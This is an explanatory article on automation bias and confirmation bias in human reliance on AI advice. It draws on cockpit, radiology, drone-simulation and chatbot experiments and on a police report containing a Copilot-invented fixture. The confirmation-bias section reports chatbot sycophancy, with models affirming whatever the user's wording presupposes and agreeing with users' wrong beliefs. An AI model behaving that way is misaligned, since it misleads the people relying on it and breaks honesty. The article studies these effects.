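# Automation bias and confirmation bias in human reliance on AI advice

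## What the two biases are and how reliance on advice is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists studied both long before chatbots existed. Either bias can lead people to accept a wrong answer from an AI system when they could have caught the error.

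An assessment that West Midlands Police wrote in October 2025 contains an answer of that kind. It covered the risks of letting fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attend a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham, England, and it gave Maccabi's most recent UK match as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. No such game took place, as any list of past fixtures would have shown. Andy Cooke (2026), the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, reports in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee in the force said the sentence came from a search with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The force's chief constable twice told members of parliament that AI had played no part, then wrote to correct himself. The Home Affairs Committee's inquiry report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), concluded that the force "failed to do even basic due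 diligence" on the information it received. The assessment was written after the decision of 16 October to exclude the fans, so the invented match in it does not explain the ban. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, was still investigating five people's conduct, including an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

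### Automation bias, complacency and confirmation bias

The term automation bias comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's work on cockpit automation in the 1990s. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition in full. It describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong machine advice although evidence against it was available. The West Ham sentence is a commission error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot for the risky clauses in a lease, read only the clauses it lists, and sign the lease without noticing a worse one that the list left out.

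The condition about available evidence matters because, if nobody in the tenant's position could have known better, the mistake is the machine's. Skitka's definition of commission errors in *Automation*, the final report of a research project for NASA, covers both the person who never looks at the other evidence and the person who looks at it and follows the machine anyway. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside, though they probably call for different remedies.

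Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which concerns how people monitor an automated system rather than how they make decisions with its help. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which developed a questionnaire on complacency, gives the elements that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than the task requires, and performance suffers as a result. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

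Confirmation bias depends on whether advice fits what a person already believes, while automation bias depends on the advice's source. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes confirmation bias in doctors, who give too much weight to evidence for the diagnosis they already suspect and ignore evidence that refutes it. If a doctor suspects pneumonia and an AI system gives the same diagnosis, both biases favour accepting it. If the system answers heart failure instead, automation bias still favours acceptance, but confirmation bias favours rejection. An observer who sees a doctor accept a wrong answer therefore cannot tell which bias was at work without knowing what the doctor believed beforehand.

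The Birmingham case also does not show why someone believed Copilot about West Ham. Cooke did find confirmation bias in the force, but that finding concerns how officers judged the likely behaviour of the Maccabi fans, whose part in earlier disorder in Amsterdam they overstated.

### Why a language model can state a falsehood fluently

Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and write answers to questions. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts well which piece of text comes next in a document. To answer a question, the model produces one piece of text after another, each a likely continuation of what precedes it. Okumura (2026) writes in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* that such models learn "conditional distributions and linguistic patterns", or roughly how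 probable some words are given others. A model can therefore write a plausible sentence that gives the date, opponent and competition for a football match nobody played. Further training and access to web search make such errors rarer, but Copilot was working as a search tool when it supplied the West Ham fixture.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review how people deal with "hallucinated information", their term for plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source or evidence. They note that correct and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. A reader who judges by the prose alone may therefore be unable to tell them apart.

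### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is what a person does with its advice. The two often occur together, but people rely on advice they distrust when they are in a hurry, and they ignore advisers they trust when they feel sure of themselves. Blanchard and colleagues add verification, which means checking an answer against other sources, as a separate step between doubt and decision. A user may suspect that an answer needs checking but use it anyway, or may reject it without finding anything wrong. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt or verification directly. When people accept a wrong answer in a study that didn't measure verification, it is often unclear whether they checked and missed the error or never checked.

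Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of how well people catch AI errors must also record how often they leave correct output alone. Otherwise a person who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

### The standard experiment

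To measure reliance, researchers need cases whose correct answers they know. They show participants advice that is right in some cases and wrong in others, without saying which, and record the participants' final answers. They then compare these with the answers people give without advice.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran a version with a chatbot. Their 359 laboratory participants each solved seven puzzles that tend to bring a wrong answer to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think of ten cents for the ball, but the correct answer is five. A control group of 121 worked alone, while the other 238 were free to consult or ignore a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the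 tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short justification.

Participants opened the chat in a little over half of the trials. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The control group solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The group with the chatbot solved 71.0% when the advice was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, counting trials in which participants didn't open the chat. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Trust did predict reliance in this study, as a participant one standard deviation higher on a trust-in-AI scale had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer.

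A control group shows how much wrong advice hurts on average, but not which individuals it misled. To identify them, researchers ask each participant for an answer before and after the advice appears. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, takes the idea of counting "negative consultations" from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. These are cases in which a person abandons a correct first judgement for wrong advice. The count leaves out errors that the person would have made anyway, so it is stricter evidence of automation bias than a tally of wrong answers. Asking for a first answer makes the study less realistic, however, since few people write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot.

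The simplest form of the experiment has four possible outcomes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, labelled them as follows.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

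The public sample of 1,592 people followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, so overreliance is not always the larger problem. These rates are far below the 79.8% that Shaw and Nave report, but the tasks were different, and Shaw and Nave counted only trials in which the participant had chosen to ask for advice. The design captures only commission errors. Every respondent received a recommendation, so nobody could overlook something because a system gave no alert.

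Some experiments also let participants decline to answer, as in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). When accuracy earned them nothing, participants with AI advice answered more questions than those without it but gave fewer correct answers. Answering extra questions cannot reduce the number of correct answers, so the advice must also have displaced some that people would have reached by themselves. An experiment that forces a choice between two answers cannot detect the reduced willingness to abstain.

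### Follow rates and weight of advice

The follow rate is the share of cases in which a person adopts the advice. It is informative only when researchers report it separately for right and wrong advice. Someone who follows 60% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice is not telling them apart, while someone who follows 90% and 30% is doing so fairly well. The gap between the two rates reflects how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong, and their overall level reflects how willing the person is to take advice. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the gap was about 13 percentage points.

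When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice, and a yes-or-no count loses information. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, an AI system answers 60,000, and the person settles on 55,000. The weight of advice is (55,000 − 40,000) / (60,000 − 40,000) = 0.75. A value of 0 means that the person kept their first guess, 0.5 means that they settled halfway between the guess and the advice, and 1 means that they adopted the advice. The value is below 0 if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it.

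Whether a high weight is a mistake depends on the true answer. A weight of 0.75 is too low if the town has 60,000 inhabitants and far too high if it has 42,000. The measure is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. This matters for confirmation bias because advice that agrees with a person may make them more confident or stop them from looking further, and the formula doesn't measure either effect.

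### How an average gain can hide automation bias

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, each with two possible answers, an AI system is right in 80 and wrong in 20. A person working alone gets 70% right in both the 80 and the 20. With the advice, the person follows 95% of the AI's right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, and gives the other answer in the remaining cases.

| Cases | Right alone | Follow rate | Right with advice |
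|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (80) | 56 | 95% | 76 |
| AI wrong (20) | 14 | 75% | 5 |
| All (100) | 70 | 91% | 81 |

Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 81% because the person gains 20 correct answers in the first row and loses 9 in the second. In the 20 cases where the AI errs, the person now gets 5 right instead of 14. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy would judge the system a success and miss this loss. Reporting the errors as a share of all cases can also hide it, because the 15 wrong answers that the person accepted are 75% of the wrong advice but only 15% of all cases.

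The average gain depends heavily on how often the AI is right. With these follow rates, accuracy with advice is 0.95*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right. Accuracy is 81% at *p* = 0.8, falls to the person's unaided 70% at about *p* = 0.64, and is 60% at *p* = 0.5. The same follow rates that raise accuracy with a strong system lower it with a weak one, or with a strong system on a type of question it handles badly.

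In real experiments too, better overall accuracy can mask worse performance when the advice is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's study, the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Participants' accuracy was 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which averages to about 51%, above the control group's 45.8%. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on nutrition decisions, participants with AI suggestions did better overall than those without, but worse on the cases where the AI was wrong. In Skitka's simulated cockpit, students with a monitoring aid handled more events correctly in total than students without one, but missed far more of the events the aid failed to announce.

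It can still be rational to rely on a good adviser. Suppose the person in the example knows that the AI is right 80% of the time and that they are right 70% of the time alone, but cannot tell in any single case whether the AI is right. Their best policy is to follow it every time, which yields 80 correct answers, even though they would also accept all 20 wrong ones, a follow rate for wrong advice of 100%. Reliance becomes automation bias when the person had evidence against the advice, or could have got it with reasonable effort, but used the AI's answer instead. The 14 correct solo answers in the example indicate that such evidence was available.

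That sign depends on the assumption that the person is equally good at both groups of cases, but the questions a machine gets wrong are often hard for people too. If the person alone would have got only 5 of the 20 right, the follow rate would still be 75%, but the advice would not have lowered their score on those cases. The faulty answers in Shaw and Nave's experiment were the same ones that tempt people who work unaided, so some participants who "followed" the chatbot into an error would probably have made the same error without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm than the 79.8% follow rate, because it compares people who got wrong advice with people who got none.

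## Automation bias from cockpits to chatbots

Psychologists first studied automation bias in cockpits, where a computer might report a fault and the pilot could check the report against the gauges. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and the evidence against a wrong answer may take an hour to find. People still seem to accept wrong output in much the same way in both settings. They pay less attention to whatever the machine handles, use its output as a shortcut to a conclusion, and feel that they share responsibility for the result.

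### How people hand a task over to a machine

People with several tasks tend to neglect the one a machine already does. Suppose a nurse looks after six patients, each with a monitor that sounds an alarm if the heart rate leaves a set range. The nurse can look in on the patients less often and use the time to prepare medicines. This is sensible as long as the alarms work, and they nearly always do. But if one fails, the nurse may take longer to notice the emergency than on a ward without monitors.

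Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not remove it. The review traced both complacency and automation bias to a shift of attention from the raw information to the machine's output. Someone who supervises an automatic system looks at the gauges less often, and someone who receives a recommendation examines less of the evidence behind it. Either person may also look directly at contrary evidence without taking it in.

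Their model includes a feedback loop. Each time a person skips a check and nothing goes wrong, the next check seems less necessary. A person who rarely checks also discovers few of the machine's errors, so its record looks better than it is. Errors without visible consequences leave the loop intact, but an obvious failure can break it.

Once attention has shifted, people can rely on the output instead of searching for evidence themselves. A radiologist who reads an X-ray unaided has to search the image, compare the findings with several possible diagnoses and settle on one. A computer's suggestion supplies a diagnosis at the start. Radiologists who treat it as one more piece of evidence still have to search the image themselves. If they stop early because they already have an answer, they may miss evidence against it.

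People often work less hard in groups than alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when spotting brief flashes on a screen. Working with a machine can have the same effect by making people feel less responsible for a task. A nurse who thinks of monitoring heart rates as something the alarm system does may feel less need to watch them.

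Attention is probably not the whole explanation. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites experiments in which people showed automation bias even with only one task, as well as inconsistent findings on time pressure. The difficulty of checking the output may have its own effect. Alberdi (2009) argued that when people miss something an alerting tool failed to flag, complacency often seems the natural explanation, but the real cause may be how they decide under uncertainty. For example, an attentive radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow may take the lack of an alert as evidence that the shadow is harmless.

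### Omission and commission errors in a simulated cockpit

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people miss more with a machine's help than without it. According to Skitka's NASA report on the experiment, 80 students each did some of a pilot's tasks in a computer simulation. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took nearly constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into a red zone.

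Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, while the map and gauges were always correct. Each student dealt with 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%). Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none, although the correct reading was on the same screen each time.

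The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it gave correct instructions 94% of the time. They still relied on it too much, so underestimating a machine's accuracy does not protect people from automation bias. Their errors were more closely related to their sense of responsibility. The more strongly students agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, the more errors they made, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, they filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so their performance may have influenced some of their answers about responsibility.

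Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the experiment as a warning and criticised the "seductively comforting displays" of automated cockpits. But the aid also prevented many errors, as the average numbers of correct responses show. The middle row is the last row minus the first.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
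| Aid silent or wrong (12) | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All (100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If those 12 events are no more serious than the rest, the aid is worth having, but in a real aircraft, the faults that a computer fails to recognise may well be the unusual and dangerous ones.

In another experiment in the NASA report, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, and Skitka found no significant difference between the two groups in either type of error. People may relax when they believe someone else is watching, which would explain the result, but the co-pilots also had to work through a sheet of multiplication problems, so a pair did not have twice the attention of a single pilot. Skitka adds that a parallel NASA study of two-person crews of real pilots also found automation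 bias.

### Wrong advice against a person's own judgement

A student who followed a wrong instruction in the simulated cockpit may never have looked at the gauge. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ruled out this explanation in a simulation of drone warfare by having participants answer once before they received advice. The researchers first reminded participants that errors could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it had shown an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

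The robot introduced itself as fallible, but its opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants half the time. In the laboratory version, which had 135 participants, 72.1% of first answers were right. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. In the online version, which had 423 participants, they changed their answer in 67.3% of cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants changed their minds about firing at similar rates. The robot did not have to look or sound human to have this effect. Online, participants changed 65.1% of their identifications when a machine disagreed in a text box, compared with 67.9% when an animated humanoid disagreed.

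Participants used some judgement about when to defer to the robot. They changed wrong first answers more often than right ones, and those who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start. Their own evidence was also weak, since they were relying on their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second. Nobody told them how well the robot was doing, and participants in the online version rated its ability at the task well above their own. If that rating had been right, changing their answers would have made sense.

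The only clue that the robot was not competent was how often it disagreed with people. If a robot were right 90% of the time and its errors were unrelated to those of a person who was right 72% of the time, the two would disagree in about 32% of rounds, or roughly four out of 12. The actual robot disagreed in about six, and few people would notice the difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people assume a machine is competent than that they ignore signs that it isn't.

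In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
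|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The gap was especially clear when the suggested rating was too high. Inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to accept these ratings.

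These figures probably exaggerate the effect of wrong suggestions. They compare images given correct suggestions with images given wrong ones, not the same images with and without advice, so they include errors the radiologists would have made anyway. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in clinical use, and that its figures do not carry over directly to practice.

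In a more recent experiment, reported by AuntMinnie in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham asked 10 readers to examine mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, to examine the same images with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. For the 14 cancer cases in the analysis that the tool failed to detect, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. These misses are omission errors, like those the students made when their aid gave no alert.

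The team also tracked the readers' eyes, which allows a direct test of the attention account. When readers examined the missed cancers with the tool, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 without it. The average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts both changes, but they amount to only about 6% and 4%, whereas detection fell by almost half. Readers may have looked at many of the cancers and judged them harmless because the tool had not marked them. That would be closer to Alberdi's explanation than to simple inattention.

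False alarms didn't mislead the readers in the same way. They correctly cleared 39% of the normal images that the tool had marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone. One reason may be that each mark came with a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a low score could reassure a reader who already had doubts about the area. On one normal image with marks scored 10 and 35, six of the 10 readers raised a false alarm alone, but only two did with the tool. However, the sample was small, and practice may have contributed to the differences because all the readers worked without the tool first.

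### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors practising in Pakistan 75 minutes each to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included critical evaluation of its output. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the doctors and planted errors in three of the six recommendations for the other half.

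About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

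The average covers all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Every participant had taken the AI course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that such a course is not enough to prevent the problem. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard with 72 doctors.

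In a reply to Qazi and colleagues, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information impairs reasoning whatever its source. A doctor who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter may also pursue it too far. If that happened in the trial, the result is a general effect of misinformation, and calling it automation bias is misleading. The trial does not test this objection, because all the planted errors came from the chatbot. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment has the same limitation.

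A better test would use the same recommendations but tell some doctors that they came from GPT-4o and others that they came from an experienced colleague. Half of each group would receive correct recommendations and half flawed ones. If the errors lowered scores equally under both labels, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If they lowered scores more under the GPT-4o label, the source would matter too. Doctors would also need the same information about the reliability of each source. Otherwise, they might defer more to the AI because they had good reason to think it more accurate.

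The trial would need another group that received no advice, because Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice with correct advice, and correct advice may itself have raised scores. If, for example, doctors on their own would have scored 78%, then the errors lowered their scores by about five points, and the rest of the unadjusted difference came from the help that the other group received. A hospital can avoid the five-point loss by not introducing the system, whereas the rest is only a benefit that doctors fail to gain when the system errs.

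Omission errors are harder to explain as an effect of wrong information, because an aid that misses an event gives no information about it. In the cockpit experiment, students missed 41% of the events that the aid missed. But a human lookout who stayed silent might have had the same effect. The experiment shows that people relax when something else is watching, but not that they relax more for a machine than for a person.

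In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) varied the source of advice by giving participants guidance from either AI or people as they tried to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that AI tools may be more likely to mislead people who have a positive view of AI. This suggests that labelling advice as coming from AI matters to some people. But people with different views of AI may also differ in other ways, and judging a face is a much simpler task than diagnosing a patient.

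The objection affects which remedy to choose more than how large the danger is. A hospital that adopts a chatbot adds a new source of mistakes, even if its doctors would have believed a colleague just as readily. But if doctors trust advice equally whether it comes from a chatbot or a colleague, teaching them about AI's particular weaknesses may help less than training them to check any second opinion.

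### How experts can give AI too little weight

Experts can also make too little use of good advice. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) hired 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. For each possible disease, the radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw some X-rays alone and others with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined judgement of five experienced specialists as the correct answer.

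The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of almost two-thirds of the radiologists. When radiologists had access to these predictions, they moved their estimates towards them but did not become more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident, with a probability close to 0 or 1, and fell when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped in cases where radiologists had been unsure by themselves and did harm where they had been sure. Clinical history, by contrast, improved their accuracy.

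Extra information should not make a perfect reasoner less accurate on average, because such a person would give it only the weight it deserves. To find out what the radiologists did instead, Agarwal and colleagues needed estimates for the same case with and without AI. Some radiologists therefore read each case several times, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The researchers compared the changes in their estimates with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. A simplified version of their model is:

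log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The odds are the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that they do not. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if they did not. Under Bayes' rule, *d* and *b* are both 1. If *b* is below 1, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They call a value above 1 automation bias. Their use of the term is narrower than Mosier and Skitka's because it covers only how people weigh the evidence, not whether they look for it.

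Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 40% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 2 to 3. The AI then makes a prediction that is four times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, giving 8 to 3, or 73%. If *b* is 0.5, the radiologist multiplies the odds by only two, the square root of four. This gives 4 to 3, or 57%, so the radiologist has made too little use of the AI.

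The model that best described the real radiologists combined automation neglect with a second error, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading although the two overlapped. If the radiologist and the AI have both reacted to the same shadow, the AI's prediction partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. In the example, it might then justify multiplying the odds by only 1.5, for a correct answer of 50%. A radiologist who still multiplies by two again arrives at 57%, which is now too high. The same habit leads to underreliance when the AI's prediction adds new information and to overreliance when it does not.

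This combination explains how the predictions could do harm even though the radiologists discounted them. Agarwal and colleagues showed mathematically that automation neglect by itself makes AI assistance less useful but never harmful. In their data, the best explanation for the harm was that radiologists counted the same evidence twice. The radiologists also took longer with AI predictions than without. The researchers calculated that in most cases either the AI or a radiologist working without it should make the diagnosis, rather than a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

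There are also signs of underreliance on chatbots. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 50 doctors worked on written cases much like those in Qazi's trial, some with access to an LLM and the others with only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors with access would have done much better if they had adopted its answers. But some may never have seen those answers, because a model's output depends on how the user describes the case and words the question.

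### When each error occurs

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Dratsch and colleagues and Qazi and colleagues planted errors and recorded how many people accepted them, a design that reveals more about overreliance than underreliance. Goh and colleagues compared doctors' average scores with those of a strong model, which reveals good advice that the doctors failed to use. The same doctors could show overreliance in the first design and underreliance in the second. *What is Human in Judgment?*, an experiment with West Point cadets and the American public, recorded both errors and found that underreliance was more common.

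Automation bias also depends on the participants and their tasks. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers for unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the outcome, and such workers often earn more if they finish quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias had experts do their usual kind of work, and similar studies among the nine found only weak evidence of it.

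However, expertise and a familiar task don't reliably protect people from automation bias. Dratsch's radiologists and Qazi's doctors had both, yet each group made many more errors after wrong advice. Their mistakes couldn't harm a real patient, and people may be more careful when the stakes are real. But the experiments by Agarwal and by Goh had no real stakes either, and their experts used good advice too little, so low stakes can't explain the whole difference.

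Overreliance seems most likely when people are unsure of their own answer and believe the machine is better at the task, as in the drone simulation. It is also likely when the machine raises no alert, so people see no reason to check, and when its advice repeats evidence they have already taken into account. Underreliance does the most harm when the machine is more accurate than the person and has detected something the person missed. Users often can't tell which of these situations they are in, because they would need to know where the machine's answer came from and how reliable it is on that type of question.

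Most of these experiments also used machines that failed far more often than a useful product would. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 mammograms and half the cases with flawed chatbot advice, and the drone robot's opinions were random. Even the cockpit aid failed in 12 of every 100 events. Users lose much less in total by trusting a system that errs once in 500 answers. But if Parasuraman and Manzey are right about the feedback loop, those users will lose the habit of checking, and each error will be harder to catch. None of these experiments tested error rates that low.

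## Confirmation bias: how prior belief decides which advice is accepted

People usually have some opinion before they ask a machine for advice. That opinion affects how they word the question, how they judge the answer and whether they look any further.

### Testing a belief with examples that fit it

Much of the research on confirmation bias goes back to a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Most people proposed sets that fitted their current guess, as Batista and Griffiths (2026) describe in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Someone who suspected "even numbers that go up in order" would try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it followed the rule. The real rule was only that the numbers increase, so 1, 2, 3 followed it too,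 but a person who tried only even numbers could never find that out.

Joshua Klayman and Young-won Ha argued in 1987 that this way of testing, which they called a positive test strategy, is often sensible. It fails in Wason's puzzle because the guess is narrower than the real rule, so every set that fits the guess gets a "yes". The strategy works well when the guess is too broad. Someone who guesses "any increasing numbers" when the real rule is "increasing even numbers" will soon try a set like 1, 5, 9, get a "no", and discover the mistake.

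Positive tests are also efficient when the event being explained is rare. Suppose a man who gets a headache a few times a year suspects red wine. He learns more from drinking a glass than from observing days without wine, most of which would pass without a headache whether or not wine is the cause. The error is to treat a positive result as strong support for a belief when the same result would have occurred even if the belief were false.

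Raymond Nickerson's 1998 review brought this work together with research on how people interpret and weigh evidence. Nickerson reserved the term confirmation bias for one-sidedness that people are unaware of, not the deliberate kind a lawyer uses to build a case. By that standard, a student shows confirmation bias if they ask a chatbot for arguments against nuclear power to find out whether it is safe, then forget that they asked for only one side. Asking for the same arguments to use in a debate wouldn't count.

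### How the wording of a question shapes the answer

Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Leung and Urminsky (2025) in which people searching the web often typed terms that reflected what they already suspected, such as "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits", instead of "caffeine health effects". The search engine returned matching pages, which reinforced their beliefs. People did not recognise that their searches were one-sided and did not correct for it without help.

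A chatbot may increase this effect because it writes an answer to suit the question, whereas a search engine can only choose among existing pages. Batista and Griffiths point out that a user who asks "Are movies getting longer, or is it just me?" is likely to get an affirming reply, and so is a user who asks whether movies are getting shorter. They cite tests by Wang and colleagues (2025), who told models from seven families that the user believed a wrong answer. The models agreed with that answer 63.7% of the time on average.

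A chatbot can mislead a user by confirming a suspicion, even when its answer is correct. Suppose a woman feels tired and suspects her new blood pressure tablets. If she asks whether the tablets can cause tiredness, the chatbot may correctly answer that they can. But it would have given the same answer if the real cause were anaemia or poor sleep, so the answer is weak evidence about her own case. If she asked what might be making her tired, she would hear about other causes too.

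Some professionals also search selectively. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 13% of psychiatrists looked for information that supported their first diagnosis and neglected evidence against it. These psychiatrists were more likely to end up with a wrong diagnosis.

Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, tested whether working with AI or receiving guidance on how to write prompts would change confirmation bias. In their preliminary results, neither made a significant difference, and participants still tended to favour information that fitted their beliefs. AI alone identified credible information better than the human groups did.

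### How people judge advice that fits their own view

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied how far people trust AI advice in mental health care. They gave professionals and psychology students written cases with a mock AI system's assessments and triage advice (how urgently a patient needs help, and what kind). Participants trusted and accepted the advice more when it matched their own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their judgement.

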